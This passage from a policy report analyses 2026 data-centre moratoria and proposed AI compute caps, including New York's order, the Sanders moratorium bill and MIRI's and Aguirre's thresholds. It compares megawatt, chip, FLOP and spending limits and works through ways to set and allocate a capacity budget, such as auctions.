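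Most projects already in the interconnection queue probably exceed both the Act's 20 MW threshold and the order's 50 MW threshold. The Senate's announcement counts 28 large data centres with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, an average of 346 MW each. The difference between the thresholds matters more for developers who can redesign a project, since a 49 MW data centre would be subject to the Act but not the order.

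The order doesn't apply to local permits, so a data centre of any size can proceed if it needs no discretionary permit from the state environmental agency. Few of the largest projects are likely to avoid needing one. For example, the plan near Massena includes 316 diesel generators, and states regulate generator exhaust. The order also doesn't affect the more than 130 data centres already operating in New York, unless they need a new state permit to expand.

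#### What happened to the Act

A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to Foley & Lardner. In late August, the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, was still asking the governor to sign it (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 2 September, along with many of the more than 750 bills from that session (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

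That is the last confirmed status of the Act. The wait alone doesn't show that Hochul had rejected it, because she was still deciding on many bills in November. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports a batch of 61 that she signed or vetoed that month.

### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate, proposing a national halt on AI data centres. Nine of the ten examples in the bill's first finding concern the effects of AI and automation, including lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction, while the other concerns a data centre's electricity use. The bill therefore has a different emphasis from most local ballot measures, although its later clauses also cover utility bills, pollution and subsidies.

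#### What counts as an AI data centre

The bill defines an AI data centre in three parts, and a facility has to meet all of them:

1. Its buildings and equipment stand on one site or on connected sites.
2. One company, or a group of companies under common control, owns or operates them.
3. They either develop or run AI models "at scale", or meet a test based on power and hardware.

The hardware test covers facilities that have a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. An inspector could check most of this without knowing what the computers were doing.

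The first two parts prevent a developer from splitting a campus into smaller data centres. Forty 24 MW buildings on adjoining plots would count as one 960 MW data centre if they had the same owner. Buildings owned by separate companies would still count separately, even on neighbouring plots.

The third part is broad because it sets no minimum size for a data centre that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. It presumably wouldn't cover a hospital with a few servers for reading X-rays, but it is less clear whether it would cover a 10 MW site that rents chips to AI start-ups. The hardware test could also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting that runs no AI models. Construction could probably continue at a film-streaming site with ordinary air-cooled racks.

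#### Building and upgrading

Under the bill, construction or upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed" from the day it became law, so half-finished projects would have to stop. By contrast, LD 307 barred only new data centres, and the New York Act exempts projects already under construction.

The ban on upgrading may matter even more to people who want to slow AI. Unlike a limit on power alone, it would stop owners from installing faster chips, so it would come closer to freezing computing capacity as well as construction. But the bill doesn't define upgrading. Filling a hall with new chips is clearly an upgrade, and replacing a failed server with the same model seems like a repair, but much ordinary maintenance falls in between because the original model may no longer be on sale.

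Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill in the House on 24 June with nine cosponsors. Her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes a ban on building new data centres and expanding existing ones. Readers of the announcement could miss the limit on replacing chips, because "expansion" usually suggests more buildings or power.

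#### What has to happen before the halt ends

The halt in the U.S. Senate bill has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passes one or more laws that meet conditions in three areas. The laws must require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release. They must ensure that AI's economic gains benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth with the public. They must also ensure that data centres built or upgraded after the halt create union jobs and do not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment, worsen climate change or receive any government subsidy.

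Those laws must also state explicitly that the halt is over, so a company could not argue in court that Congress had met the conditions by accident.

Some of the conditions are very hard to meet. Read strictly, the climate change condition might exclude any data centre that uses gas-fired electricity. It's also hard to imagine a law that could ensure AI causes no job losses. However, a later Congress could avoid the conditions by repealing the halt, since one Congress can't bind the next.

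The main practical effect of S. 4214 would be to keep data centre construction stopped when Congress can't agree on AI policy, whereas now it continues. To restart it, the industry would need a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. This would give the bill's supporters leverage over companies that have resisted regulation. Opponents could reply that a deadlock might stop construction for years, even of data centres that harm nobody.

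#### Community approval

After the halt, communities affected by a data centre would have the power to approve or reject its construction or upgrading. The bill doesn't define an affected community or specify how one would decide. A council vote or a local referendum would seem to qualify, but an advisory vote like Joliet's would not. Communities that share an aquifer or a power line with the site might also claim a say.

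Because the clause covers upgrading, residents could decide again whether to consent each time owners wanted to replace their servers with better ones. No local measure from 2026 gives voters that much continuing control over computing capacity.

The clause still amounts to a series of site vetoes, since the bill sets no national total for the period after the halt. The bill would require quarterly reports on every AI data centre, verified by inspections, and these could help a future Congress choose a total. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Later sections discuss both the reports and the export ban.

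The Senate referred S. 4214 to its commerce committee. Unless Congress passes the two bills before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Bills that limit the pace of AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills from late 2026 that deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, rather than with data centres. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR might satisfy the first condition for ending the Sanders halt, but it does not address most of the others.

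The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also covers the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities." The office could also limit "inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute is the most obvious of these inputs, so this power is the closest any of the three comes to an infrastructure budget.

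This power would still differ from a shared budget because its limits would apply to individual companies, so total capacity could grow as more companies entered the field. Officials would decide when to use the power, and neither voters nor Congress would set the limits. A limit on capabilities would also need a reliable way to measure them, whereas a limit on inputs could rely on counts of chips or operations.

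The draft has one Republican backer, Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider timing its biggest problem because most provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. States could adopt stronger rules in the meantime. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal a floor and not a ceiling.

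In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for research and development on frontier AI. The cap would start on 1 April 2027 for developers that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). From July, a state office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

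The bill does not yet specify the percentage, but any percentage cap would let a company do more research as it acquired more compute. Under a 30% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 300,000 of them for research. If it bought another million, it could use 600,000. The cap would divide each company's compute between research and other uses, such as serving customers, without limiting the total. To stop the amount used for research from growing, a legislature would have to cap the number of operations.

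Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies might move their research to smaller models, since the cap covers only work on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They recommend removing or revising this exemption because better methods are making smaller models more capable.

### Proposals for permanent public planning

When a moratorium ends, someone has to decide how much to allow. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) deals mostly with the moratorium itself and the rules that would follow. AI Now, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, developed the local and state proposals with dozens of community groups. It presents them as options from which organisers and policymakers can choose to suit local law and politics.

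AI Now's options for towns include halts, zoning rules and limits on energy use. States could impose a moratorium alone or as part of a region, protect electricity customers from extra costs and repeal tax breaks. At the federal level, AI Now recommends a halt until public protections are in place. It wants protections broad enough that a refusal in one place doesn't just move the data centre to a neighbouring community. That concern is a reason to set a shared total across a region, but AI Now doesn't describe any of its measures as one.

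The Climate and Community Institute, a left-wing climate think tank, proposes a national economic and resource planning authority that would decide democratically how many data centres are enough. Its paper *AI First*, by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, argues that local campaigns mostly affect where companies build, not whether they build, and calls a federal moratorium "a welcome start". The plan would also close excess private data centres and build publicly owned ones, so it could reduce existing capacity as well as limit growth.

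The authority would choose the total, which is the central task of an infrastructure budget. In their agenda, Yau and colleagues set social and ecological welfare as the standard for this choice and say that planning should be insulated from corporate influence. They don't specify whether voters, elected representatives or appointed planners would decide, how often they would revise the total, or how they would divide it among companies and public services. These choices affect whether the planning would be democratic in practice. For instance, an appointed board might resist lobbying better than a legislature, but voters would find it harder to remove.

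The proposal also does not settle which unit the limit would use. It refers to a sufficient number of data centres, but by the institute's figures a conventional one needs 5 to 10 MW, while Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a 5,000 MW project. A national limit of 5,000 data centres could therefore allow from 25,000 MW to 25 million MW.

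## Choosing what to cap: megawatts, chips, computation or money

Most of the limits proposed or adopted in 2026 count megawatts, largely because utilities already measure them. Megawatts are a good measure of a site's burden on the grid but a poor measure of how much AI it can train. In 90 days, a 25 MW data centre full of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, could perform more than twice the computation used to train GPT-4, and with the next generation of chips it could perform nearly five times as much. A government that wants to slow AI would do better to limit chips or computation, although public bodies have much less experience counting either.

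### Peak power and annual electricity

Peak power is the highest rate at which a site draws electricity. Utilities record it because they have to build lines and power plants for the busiest hour, and they usually base part of a large customer's bill on it. Peak power is the relevant measure for a town with an overloaded substation.

A cap in megawatts still has to define which megawatts count. New York's Act refers to "peak demand", while the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* refers to a "load" of 20 MW without defining "load". One developer planned a data centre on the former Loring Air Force Base with 24 MW of new supply and 2 MW already in the building, according to The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The 26 MW total exceeded the limit. But if "load" meant average use, and the site averaged half its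 connection, as US data centres are thought to do, it would draw 13 MW and be allowed.

Annual electricity, in megawatt-hours, is the better unit for limiting fuel use and emissions, and the same meter records it. A site that drew 25 MW all year would use 219,000 MWh. A 100 MW site could stay within that allowance by running at full power for 90 days and then shutting down. While running, it would put four times the load on the grid and could do a training run four times as large in the same time. Few owners would leave expensive chips idle for nine months, but a company with several sites could shift work between them to similar effect.

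Several bills would give regulators better figures for both units. California's AB 1577 would make owners report monthly on total electrical capacity, the capacity of the computing equipment and energy use, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). S. 4213, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require annual reports to the states on every data centre with a peak demand of 25 MW or more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) requires the state's report on data-centre load within 18 months, so legislators could have the figures sooner than the Rockefeller Institute suggested.

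### From 25 megawatts to a training run

Suppose a site is allowed to draw up to 25 MW. Some of that goes to cooling and electrical losses. With an overhead factor of 1.2, the site draws 1.2 MW for every 1 MW that reaches the servers, which leaves 20.8 MW for computing. An H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server, so the site can power roughly 15,000 chips.

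Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by 15 zeros). In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the whole site performs about 6 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same calculation works for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. According to Nvidia's specifications, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, and each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same number format.

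| Step | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 20.8 MW | 20.8 MW |
| Power per chip, with its server | 1.4 kW | 1.67 kW |
| Chips on the site | About 15,000 | About 12,500 |
| Full speed of each chip, per second | 10^15 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Speed of the site at 40% use, per second | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Total over 90 days | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

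Replacing the chips roughly doubles the site's training capacity without increasing its power draw. To hold training compute at the H100 level, a regulator would have to cut the limit from 25 MW to about 12 MW. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the speed again and would bring the Blackwell total to about 1.9 × 10^26.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Around 20 models had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP. A federal executive order used the same threshold as California, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

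The H100 site would pass the European threshold in 19 days and the Californian one in about 194. The Blackwell site would take nine days and 93 days, respectively. If either site averaged half its permitted power, its times would double. Developers may continue training past either threshold, but they take on duties such as testing and reporting.

Barry Blankenship, who campaigned for Ohio's statewide 25 MW limit, defended the figure as the only size of data centre people need for phones, laptops and Facebook, according to K99.1FM's *Ohio Attorney General certifies 'Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center' proposal*. That much power is also enough to train GPT-4 in about 39 days on H100s, if training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

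The limit would still rule out the largest projects on any one site. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, using 5 GW of power, could be possible by 2030. A 25 MW site with H100s would need about a thousand years to complete that run.

### Chips and their speed

A cap on the number of chips is easy to understand but goes out of date quickly, since a Blackwell chip counts the same as a slower H100. Total speed is a better measure because the cap does not loosen when the owner buys better hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define an "H100-equivalent" as 989 trillion operations per second, the speed of one H100 with 16-bit numbers. A limit of 15,000 H100-equivalents would allow 15,000 H100s or about 6,000 Blackwell chips.

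A cluster's usefulness for training depends on more than its raw speed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that slow memory or slow links between chips can hold back a machine with a high rated speed. They would still use operations as the main trigger because the other measures are too complicated and variable for a clear rule.

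No public register lists where AI chips are, but manufacturers and distributors have sales records. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through these companies or to inspecting data centres periodically. They rate chips that securely report their own location as much less ready. A state that wanted to cap total computing speed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on sales records and inspections.

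### Operations per run and per year

A limit on FLOP per training run comes closest to limiting a single model's capabilities, because more training compute generally produces a more capable model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes two practical advantages: developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Developers now do most of the recording of compute use, and those above the European threshold must notify regulators.

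Such a limit has no effect on the number of runs. A company with the H100 site above could respect a cap of 10^24 FLOP and still complete 46 separate runs in 90 days. It could also make a model more capable in ways that a simple count leaves out. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the effect of several:

- Fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, measurably improves general performance once it exceeds about 14% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it in US rules from 15%.
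- Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one's outputs, can cut the training compute needed by up to about ten times.
- A developer can expand a trained model instead of starting a larger one from scratch, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute.
- Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute.

The last of these is the hardest to fix by redefining training, because the extra work happens when people use the model. A limit on FLOP per period would cover that work, because it applies to every operation in a month or a year, whether a company is training a model, running experiments or answering customers. At 40% use, the H100 site performs about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A legislature could set a total in this unit for a whole state and divide it among companies, so the unit suits an infrastructure budget well.

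Public bodies don't record this total. Cloud companies know which customers rent which machines, but they would need more information to count the operations those machines perform. Barnett and colleagues consider software monitoring and controls built into chips to be at an early stage.

Every limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a developer restricted to 10^25 FLOP could match a capability that once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The same is true of a limit on total chip speed, while a megawatt limit becomes less restrictive as either methods or chips improve.

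### Capital spending

Companies report their spending as worldwide totals, so a city would have to rely on the cost stated in a permit or tax application. Whether that cost includes chips can determine whether a project reaches Janesville's $450 million trigger. At the price quoted for the Janesville campus, a 25 MW building would cost $250 million, which is below the trigger. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 15,000 of them would add roughly $470 million and bring the total to about $720 million.

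A spending cap also misses leased equipment unless it covers rent. The cap loosens over time because each dollar buys more computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth of about 30% a year in chip performance per dollar, which would double the compute available under a fixed cap in less than three years. Higher construction prices would offset some of this increase.

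California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered new models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have spared smaller companies, but it would also have gradually exempted powerful models.

### Closing the gaps in a definition

#### Splitting a campus

New York's Act treats any "combination of facilities under common ownership or control at the same site" as one data centre, so four 19 MW halls on one plot would count as 76 MW. S. 4214 has a similar rule. Maine's bill has no rule for adding facilities together. It covers "a facility within a larger structure", which stops a developer from hiding a data centre inside a warehouse, but two 19 MW halls under one roof might then count as separate facilities.

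Colorado's SB 26-102 would apply its requirements to a new data centre above 30 MW or to several with a combined peak load above 60 MW. According to Caltech's collection, it would also cover existing sites that add more than 30 MW. A site that opened at 29 MW and later added another 29 MW would stay under both 30 MW thresholds, so the rule also needs to add up successive expansions.

Scher and colleagues focus on the connections between machines rather than site boundaries. Their draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them or work together on a task. Two data halls in different towns that jointly train one model would therefore count as one cluster. Local officials would find this rule harder to enforce than one based on property lines, and a town worried about its own substation would have little need for it.

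#### Shared ownership

Four landlords could each own one hall and lease it to the same cloud company. New York's definition of control includes the power to direct an entity's management "by contract", so the halls would count together if the leases gave the tenant that power, but an ordinary lease might not. A drafter could close this gap by also counting together neighbouring halls with the same main user.

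#### Ordinary cloud computing beside AI

New York's Act mostly avoids having to identify AI because it also covers data processing, web hosting and other computing. Ohio's proposed amendment did much the same by applying to a facility "used primarily or exclusively for digital information services", according to the Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*. A large server hall inside a factory could still be exempt if officials judged the whole property together and decided that digital services were not its primary use.

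A measure meant only to slow AI needs a narrower test, such as the hardware test in S. 4214. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they apply their limit to any cluster that is fast enough and could train or run AI. Under either approach, an inspector still could not tell what a particular chip had recently been used for.

Officials may also need to find out whether a project is a data centre. Under New York's Executive Order 62, the environmental agency can require applicants to state in writing whether theirs is one before it treats an application as complete. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, consider this provision important because it reaches projects that don't describe themselves as data centres.

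#### Power generated on site

A limit on electricity from utilities alone would miss on-site gas plants. New York's Act covers facilities that receive electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, or have asked to. It therefore covers a data centre that generates its own power from pipeline gas, or one that runs on its own solar panels but uses town water. A data centre with a private well and its own fuel supply might not be covered. Ohio's wording, "aggregate monthly demand or peak load", does not specify whether on-site power counts.

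The simplest answer is to limit peak demand from all sources and require a meter on every generator. AB 1577 would provide some of the data by requiring owners to report their on-site generation by type and the fuel they burned.

### The caps that AI-safety researchers propose

Barnett distinguishes two kinds of compute cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may use in a period, and a hardware cap limits the total speed of the chips it may own and use. His example of a FLOP cap is 10^21 operations a month, which one H100 at 40% use would reach in 29 days. His example of a hardware cap is 5,000 trillion operations per second, or five H100s. Regulators could enforce the first by allocating time on centralised cloud machines or by using chips that count their own operations. For the second, they could combine a chip registry with checks on where each chip is. Barnett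 offers these as illustrations and does not specify who should choose the numbers. (A later section covers what he found about their effects.)

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard national and international limits on the computation used for AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* gives his figures. The total computation used to produce any AI output, including the model's training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

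Aguirre's method of counting also covers distillation. If a developer trains a model on text that another AI wrote, Keep the Future Human includes the computation behind that text in the new model's total, unless a person has significantly changed the text. This closes a large loophole, but the developer would need records for every model whose output ended up in its training data.

Governments would impose Aguirre's caps on AI systems hosted in their territory, and standards bodies would set the counting rules. He wants at least the United States and China to decide against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and then make an international agreement. He argues for broad public discussion of what to allow later, but his plan does not include a public vote on the caps.

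Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement sets far lower limits:

- It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
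- Any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% utilization would take almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, which the 25 MW site could do in two days. A group hiding a cluster of the permitted size therefore could not complete a banned run in any useful time.

Under the draft, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. In an urgent case, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Citizens would have no direct vote. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

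Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, mainly because he relies on other tools, including strict liability and safety licences, for systems below it. MIRI's cap would already prohibit new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more capability from each operation.

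Researchers also disagree about which way a threshold should move. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few leading systems. Aguirre expects that a cap may have to fall as methods improve. They differ because Belfield wants to direct inspectors to the largest models, while Aguirre wants to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also don't propose a public vote, would have an expert panel revise the number regularly, using tests of how much models can do with a given amount of compute.

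Voters could perhaps choose a cap's purpose and starting level, then leave experts to adjust the level by a published rule. A number fixed in a state constitution would be much harder to keep up to date.

### Matching the unit to the aim

A law can use more than one unit. Suppose a state limited a site to 25 MW of power and the computing capacity of 15,000 H100 chips. An owner who switched to Blackwell chips would reach the computing limit with about 6,000 of them, drawing 12 MW. The power limit would protect the grid, and the computing limit would stop better chips from increasing the site's capacity. To limit the state's total, legislators would have to apply both limits to the combined total for all sites.

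| Unit | Protecting the local area | Slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | Good for grid strain; water and noise need their own rules | Weak alone, because better chips do more with the same power |
| Annual electricity | Good for fuel use and emissions, but misses short peaks | Weak, for the same reason, and allows short, intense training runs |
| Number of chips | Little direct protection | Moderate, until faster chips arrive |
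| Total chip speed | Little direct protection | Strong against hardware growth, but not against better methods |
| FLOP per training run | None | Limits the largest models, but not the number of runs or how people use the models |
| FLOP per period | None | Broadest coverage, but the hardest to measure |
| Capital spending | Indirect, by discouraging large projects | Moderate at best; leasing and cheaper computing weaken it |

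## Setting the total and dividing it among uses

Setting a public budget for AI infrastructure means deciding how much capacity to allow and who gets it. Singapore comes closest to doing both. It releases data-centre capacity in batches and chooses the companies that receive it, most recently 200 MW in August 2026. Ireland sets no total but makes most new data centres provide their own power supply, and the Netherlands bars very large data centres from most of the country.

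Suppose voters in an American state approve a budget of 500 MW a year for new AI data centres, and developers would otherwise connect 1,500 MW a year. The state needs a reason for choosing 500 MW and a way to decide between applicants.

### Where the number could come from

The state could start from how much power its grid can supply. Suppose its power plants can dependably supply 12,000 MW, and the grid operator wants 15% more supply than demand in the busiest hour. The grid can then serve a peak of about 10,430 MW. If existing customers' demand peaks at 9,500 MW, and electric cars and heating will soon add 430 MW, that leaves 500 MW for data centres. This figure changes whenever a power plant opens or closes, and it isn't based on how fast AI should develop.

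The AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* recommends a local version of this check. Before a town approves a project, the developer would need a contract in which the utility confirms that it has enough existing capacity. But two developers could rely on the same spare megawatts unless the utility adds up its commitments.

A climate target can also be converted into megawatts. Data centres with 500 MW of connections, drawing half of that on average, would use 2.19 million MWh a year. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so powering the data centres entirely with gas would emit about 876,000 tonnes a year. If the state's climate plan allows them only that much, the budget is 500 MW. But if new wind and solar farms supply 80% of the electricity, the budget can rise to 2,500 MW with the same emissions. A climate target is therefore a poor basis for the total if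 the goal is to slow AI.

A permitted growth rate is simpler to calculate. A state with 5,000 MW of data centres could allow 10% growth a year, or 500 MW in the first year and 732 MW in the fifth, because the 10% applies to a larger base each year. Capacity would double in a little over seven years. The percentage still needs a justification, such as how fast utilities can build lines.

A freeze at today's level allows new data centres only as old ones close. Gujral and colleagues argue for something close to a freeze, in which people who want more data centres would have to show that expansion reduces the total burden on energy, water and public health. Few projects could pass this test. A hospital's new computing centre might save lives but still increase the hospital's electricity use.

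A freeze also favours companies that already own data centres, since they control nearly all the capacity that could become free. The state could correct this by reclaiming the megawatts of any site that closes.

### Changing the total later

Setting the budget every year would let voters react to rising bills or a new power plant. But a data centre takes years to plan and connect, and lenders will not finance one that could lose its power at the next election. An annual vote works better if it changes only the amount of new capacity and leaves existing rights alone.

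The measure could also reduce the budget by formula. A 500 MW budget that shrinks by 5% a year would be 407 MW in the fifth year, and developers would know the cuts in advance. The cuts would have to be much steeper to keep the computing capacity added each year from growing as chips improve.

An expiry date is meant to force a new decision on the cap, but the drafters have to say what happens if nobody makes one. If the cap lapses, its opponents only need to block the renewal, but if the last number carries over, its supporters have the advantage.

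A reserve covers unforeseen needs. The state might hold back 25 MW in case a public laboratory urgently needs computing during an epidemic. It also needs a plan for when the grid runs short. AI Now wants cities to keep the right to cut a data centre's supply during a heatwave or similar crisis. State legislators from the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, have proposed that new data centres there accept interruptions at times of peak demand. If data centres reliably switch off in the busiest hours, the grid can supply more of them, and a budget based on spare capacity can be larger.

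### Who gets a share

Interconnection queues are mostly first come, first served. This is easy to run, but it leads developers to file early for projects they may never build.

A lottery ends the race and gives a small company the same odds as a large one. It also attracts people who don't intend to build. In the 1980s the US communications regulator used lotteries to assign many mobile-phone licences and received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators who planned to resell. A large deposit would discourage such applications.

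Officials can instead score each project by its public benefit, which is the most direct way to consider what the capacity is for. But they have to compare things as different as a cancer-research cluster and a promise of 300 jobs. Applicants also have a reason to promise more than they will deliver.

An auction gives capacity to the highest bidders. Suppose the state reserves 100 MW of its 500 MW for hospitals, universities and public research, which New York exempts from its halt. It then auctions the other 400 MW. Companies bid a price per MW-year, which is the right to draw up to one megawatt for one year.

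| Bidder | MW requested | Bid per MW-year | MW won | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | $90,000 | 150 | $6.0 million |
| B | 100 | $70,000 | 100 | $4.0 million |
| C | 120 | $55,000 | 120 | $4.8 million |
| D | 80 | $40,000 | 30 | $1.2 million |
| E | 200 | $30,000 | 0 | None |

The three highest bidders take 370 MW, so D receives only the remaining 30 MW. Every winner pays the lowest winning bid, $40,000 per MW, and the state collects $16 million a year. Because A pays the same price whether it bids $90,000 or $60,000, it has little reason to hide what the capacity is worth to it.

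The five companies ask for 650 MW in total, and the developers of the other projects would rather wait or leave than pay $30,000. That price is small compared with the cost of electricity. According to AI Now, large industrial users in Oregon used to pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site that used half its connection's capacity on average would pay about $350,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity. Bids could still be low in practice, because a developer who can build in the next state will pay only for the advantage of building in this one.

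Reserving 100 MW does not reduce the state's revenue here. If the state auctioned all 500 MW, E would win 50 MW, the price for everyone would fall to $30,000, and the state would collect $15 million. D and E bear the cost of the reservation, losing capacity they value at $3.5 million a year.

An auction favours rich companies, and an AI developer with billions of dollars from investors can easily outbid a firm that models floods. The state could limit any one company to 100 MW, although it would have to check whether several bidders had the same owner.

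Tradable permits let companies resell their shares. Suppose the state gives the 400 MW away to the first applicants, and C, D and E apply first. Together they want exactly 400 MW, so A and B get nothing, even though they value the capacity most. If trading is legal, A and B can buy 250 MW at $40,000 per MW a year, taking all of E's share and 50 MW of D's. Each company ends up with the same capacity as it would have under the auction, but D and E collect $10 million a year because they applied early, and the public collects nothing.

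Trading can also defeat the purpose of scoring. If a company wins capacity for medical research and sells it to a chatbot developer, the public loses the benefit that justified the award. Capacity in one place also can't always replace capacity in another. A permit from a rural area with spare power lines may be useless near an overloaded city substation.

### Charging a price instead of setting a total

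The state could drop the cap and charge a fee of $40,000 per MW-year to any company that wants to connect. If the bids in the example are accurate, A, B, C and D would pay it and connect 450 MW, close to the 400 MW in the auction. The gap between the two totals becomes large when officials misjudge demand.

| What companies will pay | Result of a 400 MW cap | Result of a $40,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
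| Half the bids above | Price falls to $20,000 | 150 MW connects |
| The bids above | Price is $40,000 | 450 MW connects |
| Twice the bids above | Price rises to $80,000 | 650 MW connects |

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which kind of error costs society more in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Applied to data centres, his result depends on two slopes. Let b be how quickly the harm from one more megawatt rises as the total grows, and c how quickly the value of one more megawatt to companies falls. If officials' uncertainty about that value has a variance of σ², the expected advantage of a price over a cap is:

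σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

A cap is better when b is larger than c, and a price is better when c is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the wrong choice worse but does not change which choice is right. The formula assumes that both slopes are constant and that uncertainty about value is unrelated to uncertainty about harm.

When a grid is near its limit, a few extra megawatts can cause a blackout, so harm rises steeply and a cap makes sense. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever data centre causes it, which favours a price. For the risks of AI itself, the choice between a cap and a price depends on what a person believes about those risks. Someone who thinks the danger rises sharply above a certain amount of compute has a good reason to want a national or international cap, rather than a state one, because one state's 500 MW hardly changes the world total.

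A state can also combine a cap with a set price. It could auction 400 MW and promise to sell more at $80,000, so that the cap holds unless demand is extraordinarily high. Some carbon markets release extra allowances at a set price for the same reason.

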